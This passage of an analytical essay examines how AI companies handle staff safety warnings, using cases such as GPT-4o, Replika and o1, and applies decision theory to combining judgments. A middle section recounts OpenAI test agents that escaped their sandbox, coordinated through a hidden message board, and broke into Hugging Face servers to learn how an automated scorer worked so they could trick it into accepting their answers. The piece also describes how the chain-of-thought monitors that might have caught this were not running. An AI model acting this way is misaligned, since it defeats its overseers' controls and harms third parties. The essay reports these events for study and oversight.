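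Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, met senior OpenAI leaders two weeks later. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported his disappointment that they had brought "no substantial new safety measures". In April, Altman apologized in a letter to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police (Fortune, 2026). The province's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

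The employees who feared violence were right about this user. It is much less certain that a call to the police would have saved anyone. Officers had already been to her home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. News of the conversations might have led them to keep the guns away for longer, or it might have changed nothing.

The leaders also had to consider other users who write alarming things to a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 users do so each year and one of them later kills people. Reporting all 1,000 would send the police to 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Whether the chance to stop a massacre justifies those reports depends on risk tolerance.

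The word "imminent" may have mattered more than any estimate of the risk. The attack came about eight months after the conversations. Even if someone at OpenAI had known in June that it would happen in February, it would arguably not have been imminent, and the rule would not have required a report. Staff who wanted to call the police were in effect arguing against the rule. In its published community safety policy, OpenAI commits to notifying the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk, and mental health experts help it judge difficult cases.

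### Warnings that companies heeded

Murati refused to delay GPT-4o, but she had sometimes delayed earlier models when safety teams asked for more time, over the commercial teams' objections. Kahn and colleagues mention these delays in one sentence of a long article about launches that went ahead. They don't name the models, and it isn't known whether the extra tests found anything. Similar delays may go unreported, because reporters have little to write about when a launch slips by two weeks and then goes well.

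OpenAI staff had argued earlier about AI companions, and the cautious side seems to have won. In 2020 an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought letting Replika use the technology was risky, but some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

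Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish that Krueger's warning was the reason for the rule, so this is only a probable case of a company listening. The rule also did not last, and by late 2025 OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults. Krueger, who had resigned the year before, later said that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI took the warning about its flattering update seriously, but later faced similar pressure to reverse course. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't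 connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Cautious leaders and doubtful warnings

At Google, leaders were at first more cautious than many of their staff. Before the code red, the company had not released a chatbot to rival ChatGPT, although its researchers had done much of the underlying work. Its own engineers sometimes struggled to get access to its most advanced models. Some employees wanted to release the technology as soon as possible because public feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbots, welcomed the faster pace after the code red.

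In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that releasing an AI tool too early carried a "reputational risk". Within about two months, the error in the Bard video had cost Google nearly $100 billion in market value. By the test used for employees' warnings, this one was also vindicated, and Google ignored it even though it came from the company's own leaders.

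Caution can also look excessive afterwards. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator much weaker than ChatGPT, because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages over the year, and the wave of abuse it feared did not follow. When OpenAI published an account of its safety philosophy in 2025, its former policy lead Miles Brundage accused it of rewriting "the history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", according to Fortune (2025). The harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew in 2019 what people would do with such a model, and releasing it in stages was an easy way to find out.

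The objections to o1 are harder to classify as right or wrong. Some employees thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough, while Altman wanted to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said afterwards that the company had evaluated the model rigorously and delivered it safely. The quiet launch proves the objectors wrong if they expected a disaster, but not if they thought a half-finished model carried a small, unnecessary risk, because a small risk usually causes no harm.

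In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. It would be misleading to count this among predictions that failed, though it is often treated as the standard example of a false alarm. Lemoine was making a claim about what the chatbot was, and scientists have no agreed way to check whether a machine has experiences. No later event could have proved him right in the way that the behavior of Meta's chatbots proved its safety staff right. One can still think his evidence was poor, since a system trained on human writing will readily produce talk of feelings.

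### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Overruled staff may be right far less often than three vindicated warnings out of five would suggest, as a hypothetical example shows. Imagine that employees across the industry give 1,000 warnings, of which 5% are sound, meaning that events would prove them right if nobody acted on them. Executives overrule 90% of all warnings and are no better than chance at picking out the sound ones. The press reports 40% of the sound warnings that were overruled, because something went wrong, and 1% of the unsound warnings that were overruled.

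| | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Overruled | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Overruled and reported | 18 | about 9 | about 68% |

AI company staff who gave warnings were right one time in twenty, but they were right in two thirds of the roughly 27 cases that news readers will see.

The size of the distortion depends on how much likelier a sound warning is to reach the press:

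odds among reported warnings = odds among overruled warnings × (share of sound ones reported ÷ share of unsound ones reported)

In the example, there are 45 sound warnings for every 855 unsound ones among those overruled, which gives odds of about 0.053. The press is 40 times as likely to report a sound warning as an unsound one, so the odds among reported warnings are about 2.1, or roughly two to one. If the press were equally likely to report either kind, the same news coverage would mean that about 68% of overruled warnings were sound. The published cases can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many warnings never reached a reporter.

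Press coverage probably strongly favors warnings that turned out to be right. The debate over the Tumbler Ridge user became public only after eight people had died. If she had never hurt anyone, no newspaper would have learned that a dozen employees argued about her account. Likewise, if users had loved HH, OpenAI would have had no reason to disclose that its testers disliked it.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides some sound warnings too. The emails from Meta's safety staff became public only through a lawsuit, and the people who talked to Kahn and colleagues asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements. If the press reported only 10% of the sound warnings in the example, the share of reported cases that looked vindicated would fall from 68% to about 34%, even though the staff's judgment had not changed.

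Executives also get a distorted picture, because they never see the harms they prevent. In the example, they heed 100 warnings, 5 of which are well-founded. After 100 delays and no disasters, Owen could easily conclude that his testers are always wrong, while a newspaper reader concludes that they are usually right.

A company could get a better figure by recording each warning when an employee gives it, along with the harm the employee predicts and a date for checking whether that harm occurred. It would still have to guess what would have happened if it had ignored the warnings it acted on.

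Even with a reliable success rate, deciding how many warnings to heed requires weighing the harms against the benefits of release. Suppose heeding a warning always prevents any harm but gives up the release's benefit, counted as 1 unit. Heeding all 900 overruled warnings would then prevent 45 harms and give up 900 units of benefit. Ruth counts each harm as 100 units, or 4,500 in total, so she would heed them all. Owen counts each harm as 20 units, or 900 in total, so he would be indifferent between heeding them all and overruling them all.

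## What happened at OpenAI between the alert of June 2026 and the dismissals of October?

OpenAI staff saw signs in May and June 2026 that the company's AI agents were getting around the limits of their test environment, but the testing continued. In July the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By October 1 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the break-in. The company has published a detailed account of the break-in and very little about the dismissals.

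### Who knew what before the break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards during the test to measure the models' full abilities. It meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they had learned to leave each other notes on a shared internal service, which became a message board. OpenAI described its staff's part in these events in a technical report on August 26:

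| Date | Who | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | On-call staff | An alert, which they traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders | Agents had taken control of the shared service | Took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew of; tests resumed on July 7 |
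| July 19–20 | Security staff | A new alert, then evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8. Over the next five days they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

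The team in May and the on-call staff in June both knew that agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on July 5 the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, so they didn't overrule a warning about it. OpenAI has not explained whether nobody told them or they didn't recognize what they had heard. The security team erased the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the shared service, and the agents soon made a new one.

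### Was it a mistake to let the test continue on June 27?

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have" done so.

OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, but they may have thought the alert showed the test working as intended, since a hacking test produces signs of hacking. Thiokol's engineers had come to accept damaged seals in a similar way. However, the agents were supposed to attack the targets in the test, and moving through OpenAI's own network was not part of it.

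Suppose Ruth is on call and sees 100 alerts of this kind, three of which will lead to a serious break-in if she does nothing. Pausing a test does 1 unit of harm and a break-in does 50. If she never pauses, she will be right 97 times out of 100, but the three break-ins will do 150 units of harm. Pausing every time would do only 100, so never pausing would be the wrong choice despite her excellent record of dismissing false alarms.

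OpenAI now requires people in this position to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If Ruth can clear 80 of the 97 false alarms in that time, she will pause 20 tests, for a total loss of 20 units, assuming that a pause always prevents the break-in. She also avoids the position of the Columbia engineers, who had to show that the damage was serious before they could get pictures of it.

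But the new rule might not have changed the decision on June 27. The on-call staff investigated the alert and explained it correctly. Under the new rule, that explanation should lead to a pause, but someone who considers all hacking during a hacking test normal could still call the alert a false alarm.

Stopping that one test might not have prevented the break-in either. On July 5 the responders had much stronger evidence and took the whole service offline, but the agents got out again through a different flaw three days later. A pause in June would have helped most if someone had used it to find out what information the agents were exchanging.

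The advice on June 27 against stopping the test is the first clear misjudgment in OpenAI's account, and it came from on-call staff rather than executives. Giving more weight to lower-ranked staff would not by itself have helped that day, because there is no sign that anyone on call wanted to stop the test. This lesson is limited because OpenAI did not state how senior the on-call staff were or whom they "advised". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they made the decision themselves. If a manager accepted their advice, that manager shares responsibility.

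### What two employees had already told executives

OpenAI's account leaves out an earlier disagreement. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the agents went out of control. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

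The break-in supports the employees' concern. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehavior, but they were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. The company now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of the break-in, which vindicates the employees' warning if this is the kind of monitoring they wanted. The published excerpts don't make clear whether it is.

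It is less certain how much difference monitoring would have made. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors, so the ones it had in July might have done worse. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and on June 27 people received an alert and let the test continue.

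A rule that gave more weight to everyone below the executives would have strengthened both the two employees' request and the on-call staff's advice. The request was easier to judge on its merits because more monitoring would have shown whether the employees' worry was justified, whereas continuing the test on June 27 left OpenAI depending on the staff's interpretation.

The Times report does not name the executives who answered the emails. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adds that employees said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions. The employees said Altman was not deeply involved. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

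David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, made a broader criticism when he resigned in early October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that the company works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. If he is right, better judgment by the people on call would reduce the damage but not remove the cause. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

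### The slowdown and the outside investigation

OpenAI became much more cautious once it understood what had happened. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, and Axios reported that the company had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI made these decisions in the same weeks as the disputed breakup of its Preparedness team.

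OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it passed early warnings upward had contributed to the break-in. It promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It matters who holds those last two powers. If an on-call engineer can stop a test but only a senior person can restart it, a mistaken stop only delays the test, and a second person has a chance to catch a mistaken restart. OpenAI did not specify in the blog post which people or ranks will hold either power.

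OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at its offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had first planned on two days and invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from the company for the assessment. They also stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

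According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI gave the independent firms about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The firms identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

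The investigators studied the agents' behavior and had much less opportunity to study the people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that OpenAI had dated the incident from July 7 to July 13. Those dates exclude the June alert, the July 5 response and what the internal team saw in May. The full report gives a wider range, starting on June 26, but the transcripts mostly cover the later week.

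Public information about OpenAI's own judgments therefore comes from the company and from employees who talked to reporters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyze their training data. To learn why the test continued on June 27, those researchers would also need to interview the on-call staff and read the messages the staff sent that day.

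### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On September 12, Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. The next day, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* that the three were accused of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside safety organization.

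The three gave their own accounts on October 8, in posts on X and in an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to each | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
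| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment, helped investigate the break-in, and worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable | He talked too much to outside safety organizations | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she opened a sensitive message by accident |

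Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. After a meeting with the head of safety, a guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said she had asked the IT department to remove her access to the executive's inbox, but it had not. The messages appeared in her own inbox without showing whom they were for. She said she told the executive about the accident within minutes.

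They addressed the letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information for an article in The Information about designs that would supposedly make models harder to monitor. They also mentioned rumors about a memo shared with the board, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them. Their larger complaint was that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In their view, people can't work safely with outside experts if they can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier.

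The letter contains three main requests:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company.
- It should not move ahead with developments that make its models' reasoning harder to monitor.
- It should publicly support open discussion of safety, inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organizations.

OpenAI responded the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's further claim that each had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI also shared a memo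 in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that Wang opened a message meant for an executive. OpenAI also says it remains committed to outside evaluators, so the two sides have the same stated goal.

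OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether the researchers broke them. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", but the researchers say that while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation, the company was still developing its policies for it. Both could be partly right, because a general ban on sharing confidential material can be clear and still leave someone unsure whether it covers a transcript that an invited investigator has asked to see.

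The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's motives. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next. Her own case is weak evidence for that, because the reason she reports for her dismissal involves neither. The evidence would be stronger if other employees had opened a misdirected email, reported it at once and kept their jobs.

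OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to interpret. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three dismissed employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it involved that work. But Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. METR declined to comment.

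OpenAI alleges a pattern of violations but has given no specifics, so outsiders don't know what information the three supposedly mishandled, who received it, which policies they are accused of breaking or when OpenAI wrote those policies. Employers rarely publish the findings of personnel investigations, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that its findings are weak, but it leaves other employees unable to tell what they should avoid. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the findings since October, and no independent body seems to have reviewed them.

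### Why support from senior people may not be enough

Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni did his work with other companies "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". He understood that senior people supported it. Some of the letter's recipients sit on the board and may know whether this is true. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied it.

If it is true, unclear rules can leave an employee exposed even when people near the top know about the work and approve of it. But executives can know about a project without approving every document that leaves the company, and the letter doesn't claim that they approved every one.

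Owen might tell Ruth over lunch that he is glad she is helping an outside evaluator. A month later, the security team finds that she sent the evaluator a file containing four transcripts. Owen can honestly say that he supported the project and never saw the file. She would be much safer with an email from him naming the file, the recipient and the date. Without one, she is relying on his real authority in a dispute that the company will probably settle by its written rules.

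Unclear rules are most dangerous for people whose jobs require contact with outsiders. Suppose an employee has a 1% chance of unknowingly breaking a rule in each exchange with an outside evaluator. If Ruth has 40 exchanges during an investigation, her chance of breaking a rule at least once is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), compared with 1% for an equally careful colleague who has only one. She could protect herself by answering fewer of the evaluator's questions, but then the evaluator might never learn what she left out.

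## How should judgments from different ranks be combined?

A company gets the most from its staff's risk judgments if it weights each person's judgment by how often they are right, whatever their rank, and collects the judgments before anyone hears what the boss thinks. It also has to choose how many people must approve a release. Requiring more approvals stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones, so people with different risk tolerances will want different rules even if they agree on the facts.

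### How much weight should each person get?

Suppose Owen answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ruth's agent is dangerous, correctly 75% of the time, while Ruth and a fellow tester are each right 65% of the time. Research from other fields gives little reason to assume that higher rank brings such an advantage, but the testers' opinions matter even if it does.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush studied this kind of problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They considered people who share the same objectives but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. If people judge independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the best rule is a weighted vote. A person who is right with probability p gets this weight:

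weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Owen's weight is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10, and each tester's is ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) = 0.62. The two testers together have 1.24, so they outweigh him when they agree. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

The logarithm comes from the way evidence changes odds. If danger and safety start out equally likely, Owen's judgment of "safe" makes the odds 3 to 1 in favor of safety. The two testers' judgments of "dangerous" each divide those odds by 1.86, which brings them to 0.87 to 1, or about a 53% chance of danger. Logarithms turn this multiplying and dividing into adding and subtracting, so a weighted vote can combine the judgments.

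*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* examines when the weighted vote gives the same result as one person, one vote. With three people, it does if the most accurate person's vote has less weight than the other two votes combined. A majority of Owen and the two testers is right 76.4% of the time, slightly more often than Owen alone. If Owen were right more than 77.5% of the time, his weight would exceed the testers' combined weight of 1.24, and he should decide alone.

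The gain grows with more people. A majority of five testers is right 76.5% of the time, although each tester is less accurate than Owen. The best weighted vote of Owen and the five testers is right 81.7% of the time. This vote overrules him only when at least four of the five testers disagree with him.

A company rarely knows these percentages. If Owen was right on 15 of his last 20 calls, his true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, and his weight anywhere from almost zero to 2.3. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that when people's abilities are only partly known, following the best expert is much more likely than majority vote to be the ideal rule, especially in large groups. A company can follow that rule only if it can identify its best expert.

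### A minority opinion can still decide the matter

The weighted vote selects the answer more likely to be correct, but a company may want to hold back a model even when it is probably safe. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush link the best rule to the decision maker's preferences as well as the advisers' abilities.

If releasing a dangerous model is four times as bad as holding back a safe one, the company should hold back any model with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. Suppose Ruth says "dangerous" while Owen and the other tester say "safe". The two testers' judgments cancel out, and Owen's leaves a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. That is above 20%, so the company should hold the model back even though Ruth was outvoted two to one.

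This result depends on starting with even odds. If only one model in ten is dangerous, the same three opinions imply about a 3.6% chance that this one is, and the company should release it. Ruth and Owen would need to agree on how common dangerous models are before they could agree on how much her lone warning should count.

The theory can't combine their risk tolerances because it assumes they have the same objectives. Owen's forecasting record could be a reason for a company to give his forecasts more weight, but not to adopt his risk limit.

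### Who should speak first?

If five testers repeat Owen's judgment, the group is right 75% of the time, the same as Owen alone. The vote looks unanimous, but it reflects only one opinion, so the benefit of asking the testers is lost.

Colleagues also influence one another when no boss is present. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the bets that Google employees made on company events when they sat within a few feet of each other. If the five testers share a single opinion half the time and judge independently the other half, their majority is right only about 71% of the time, which is less often than Owen alone.

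Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, show how the order of speakers can destroy information even when everybody is rational. In their model, experts speak in turn and care only about appearing well informed. An expert whose evidence contradicts the view in the room has to consider that her evidence may be wrong. If the room is surer of its view than she is reliable, she protects her reputation by agreeing. She reports what she really found only if:

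1 − r ≤ q ≤ r

Here r is how often she is right, and q is the probability of danger given the evidence so far. Ruth's r is 65%, so she speaks honestly only while q is between 35% and 65%.

If Owen speaks first and says "safe", q drops from 50% to 25%, and Ruth and the other tester will then both say "safe" whatever they found. If the testers speak first, Ruth's "dangerous" raises q to 65%, and her colleague can still disagree. Owen's opinion then decides the outcome if the testers disagree. If they agree, he goes along with them, which does no harm because their combined findings are stronger evidence than his opinion. The group is right 76.4% of the time with the testers first and 75% with Owen first.

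Letting junior people speak first is an ancient idea. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite the Talmud, under which the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases. US Supreme Court justices traditionally discussed cases in descending order of seniority but then voted in ascending order, reportedly largely to protect junior justices from pressure.

However, having junior people speak first isn't always best. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, four experts are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. Suppose the three less accurate experts have found signs of danger and the most accurate has not. Together, their findings imply a 62.5% chance of danger. If they speak in ascending order of accuracy, the first two raise the estimated chance of danger to 75%. That is above the third expert's 73.5%, so she would say "dangerous" whatever she had found, and her listeners learn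 nothing from her. The fourth then says "safe", the estimate falls to 37.5%, and the company releases the model. If the fourth expert speaks before the third, the estimate falls to 37.5% before the third speaks. Her opinion is then informative and raises the estimate to 62.5%, so the company holds the model back.

With five or more experts of nearly equal accuracy, no speaking order brings out everything they know. Asking everyone at the same time avoids the problem if danger and safety start out equally likely, but at most AI launches people expect the model to be safe. If everyone starts from a 5% chance of danger, a tester who is right 65% of the time will say "safe" even on a private form when she finds danger, because her finding is more likely to be wrong than right.

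This bleak result assumes that experts have no stake in the decision and can't prove what they found. Neither assumption quite fits Ruth, who may care more about preventing harm than about her reputation and has four transcripts as evidence. A company would therefore lose less information if it asked testers what they observed before asking whether the AI model is safe.

### Why subordinates echo the boss

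Employees can start copying their boss's judgment before a meeting begins. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to conform when a firm rewards them according to a supervisor's subjective view of their work. *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains why. Suppose a boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating something, but nobody will learn the true answer. He can judge her estimate only by comparing it with his own rougher one, so she has a reason to spend her time finding out what he thinks.

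Suppose Ruth's evidence points to a 2% chance of serious harm, but she correctly guesses that Owen's estimate is 0.1% and reports the midpoint, 1.05%. Owen averages her report with his own estimate and gets about 0.58%. If she had reported 2%, he would have gotten 1.05%. He has given his own estimate three quarters of the weight while believing he gave it half. If the limit for release is 1%, he would release the model only because of this extra weight.

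Prendergast found that firms may do better without incentive pay. Dropping it keeps employees honest but gives them less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can produce both effort and honesty. Either way, an AI company can reduce the pressure on testers to agree with their manager by rewarding them for accurate forecasts of the next round of trials, since their manager's opinion can't change the results.

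Overcoming Bias objects that a boss who understood the theory would hide his views until his staff had finished, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear early. One explanation is that the boss has a boss too. If senior executives judge Owen partly by whether his team agrees with him, he gains from telling the team what to say. Asking him to keep his opinion to himself may then fail unless the executives stop treating agreement as a sign of competence.

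There is some evidence that companies do worse when other top executives owe their positions to the chief executive. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues classed top executives as independent in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance* if they joined the firm before the current chief executive took over. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders earned less after large acquisitions. This held after the researchers accounted for other features such as board independence.

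Independent executives may have stopped some bad acquisitions, but the link could also arise when a struggling firm's new chief executive replaces the old team. The measure is also of little use for companies still run by their founders, since hardly anyone there can have arrived before the chief executive, and these companies need another source of disagreement.

### How many people should have to approve a release?

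Many organizations reduce each person's view to a yes or a no and require a certain number of yeses. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyzed the trade-off this creates between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. If n people each approve a project with probability p, and k of them must say yes, then:

chance of approval = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

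C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Now let three independent reviewers each make the wrong call 20% of the time, on dangerous and safe models alike:

| Who must approve | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 0.8% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, requiring all three approvals instead of two blocks about one more dangerous model (0.96 on average) and about 35 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 36 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Owen puts this ratio at 20, so he wants majority rule. Ruth puts it at 100, so she wants unanimity, and at that ratio majority rule would be worse than releasing nothing.

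Sah and Stiglitz also conclude, more generally, that a company should require more than a majority if a project picked at random would lose money on average and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. A simple majority is best if a random project would break even and the two errors are equally likely.

When every level in a chain of command must approve a project, the error rates are the same as under unanimity, but there is less work because each level reviews only what the level below approved. The three reviewers would carry out about 232 reviews of the 100 models instead of 300.

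Warnings often pass through the same chain with the opposite effect. If Ruth has to convince two managers and Owen before her warning stops a release, any one of the three can let the model through, so a company with three layers of review can still be using its most permissive rule.

Adding reviewers reduces both kinds of error. Under majority rule, going from three reviewers to five cuts each error rate from 10.4% to 5.8%. Sah (1991) points out that complete reliability would take infinitely many reviewers, at infinite cost. More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers rely on the same summary and always reach the same verdict, requiring unanimity lets through 20% of dangerous models, 25 times as many as with independent reviewers.

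### The danger of one person acting alone

A rule that lets any one person go ahead becomes riskier as the group grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, then:

chance that someone goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

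In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an action would do 1 unit of net harm, and people's estimates of its value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With five people, there is a 58% chance that at least one does. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. They also mention Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

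The same arithmetic applies when any one person can stop something. If ten testers can each veto a release and each wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, about 40% of safe models will face a veto. This is a strong argument against giving every tester a permanent veto, but a much weaker one against letting a tester delay a launch by 48 hours.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could each act alone share their evidence and consider what it would mean to be the only one who wants to act. In their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the action seems to have any positive value. If four people could each act, none should do so unless they estimate the action's value at more than one standard deviation of error. Ruth could apply this to a veto by asking why nine colleagues with access to the same logs had not used their own vetoes. They may know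 something reassuring, or perhaps none of them opened the logs.

A culture that took this advice too far could silence people who are right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't support their principle. The curse gives Ruth no reason to keep a warning to herself. If she tells Owen the model is dangerous, he still makes the decision, but with more information.

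### Writing judgments down before discussing them

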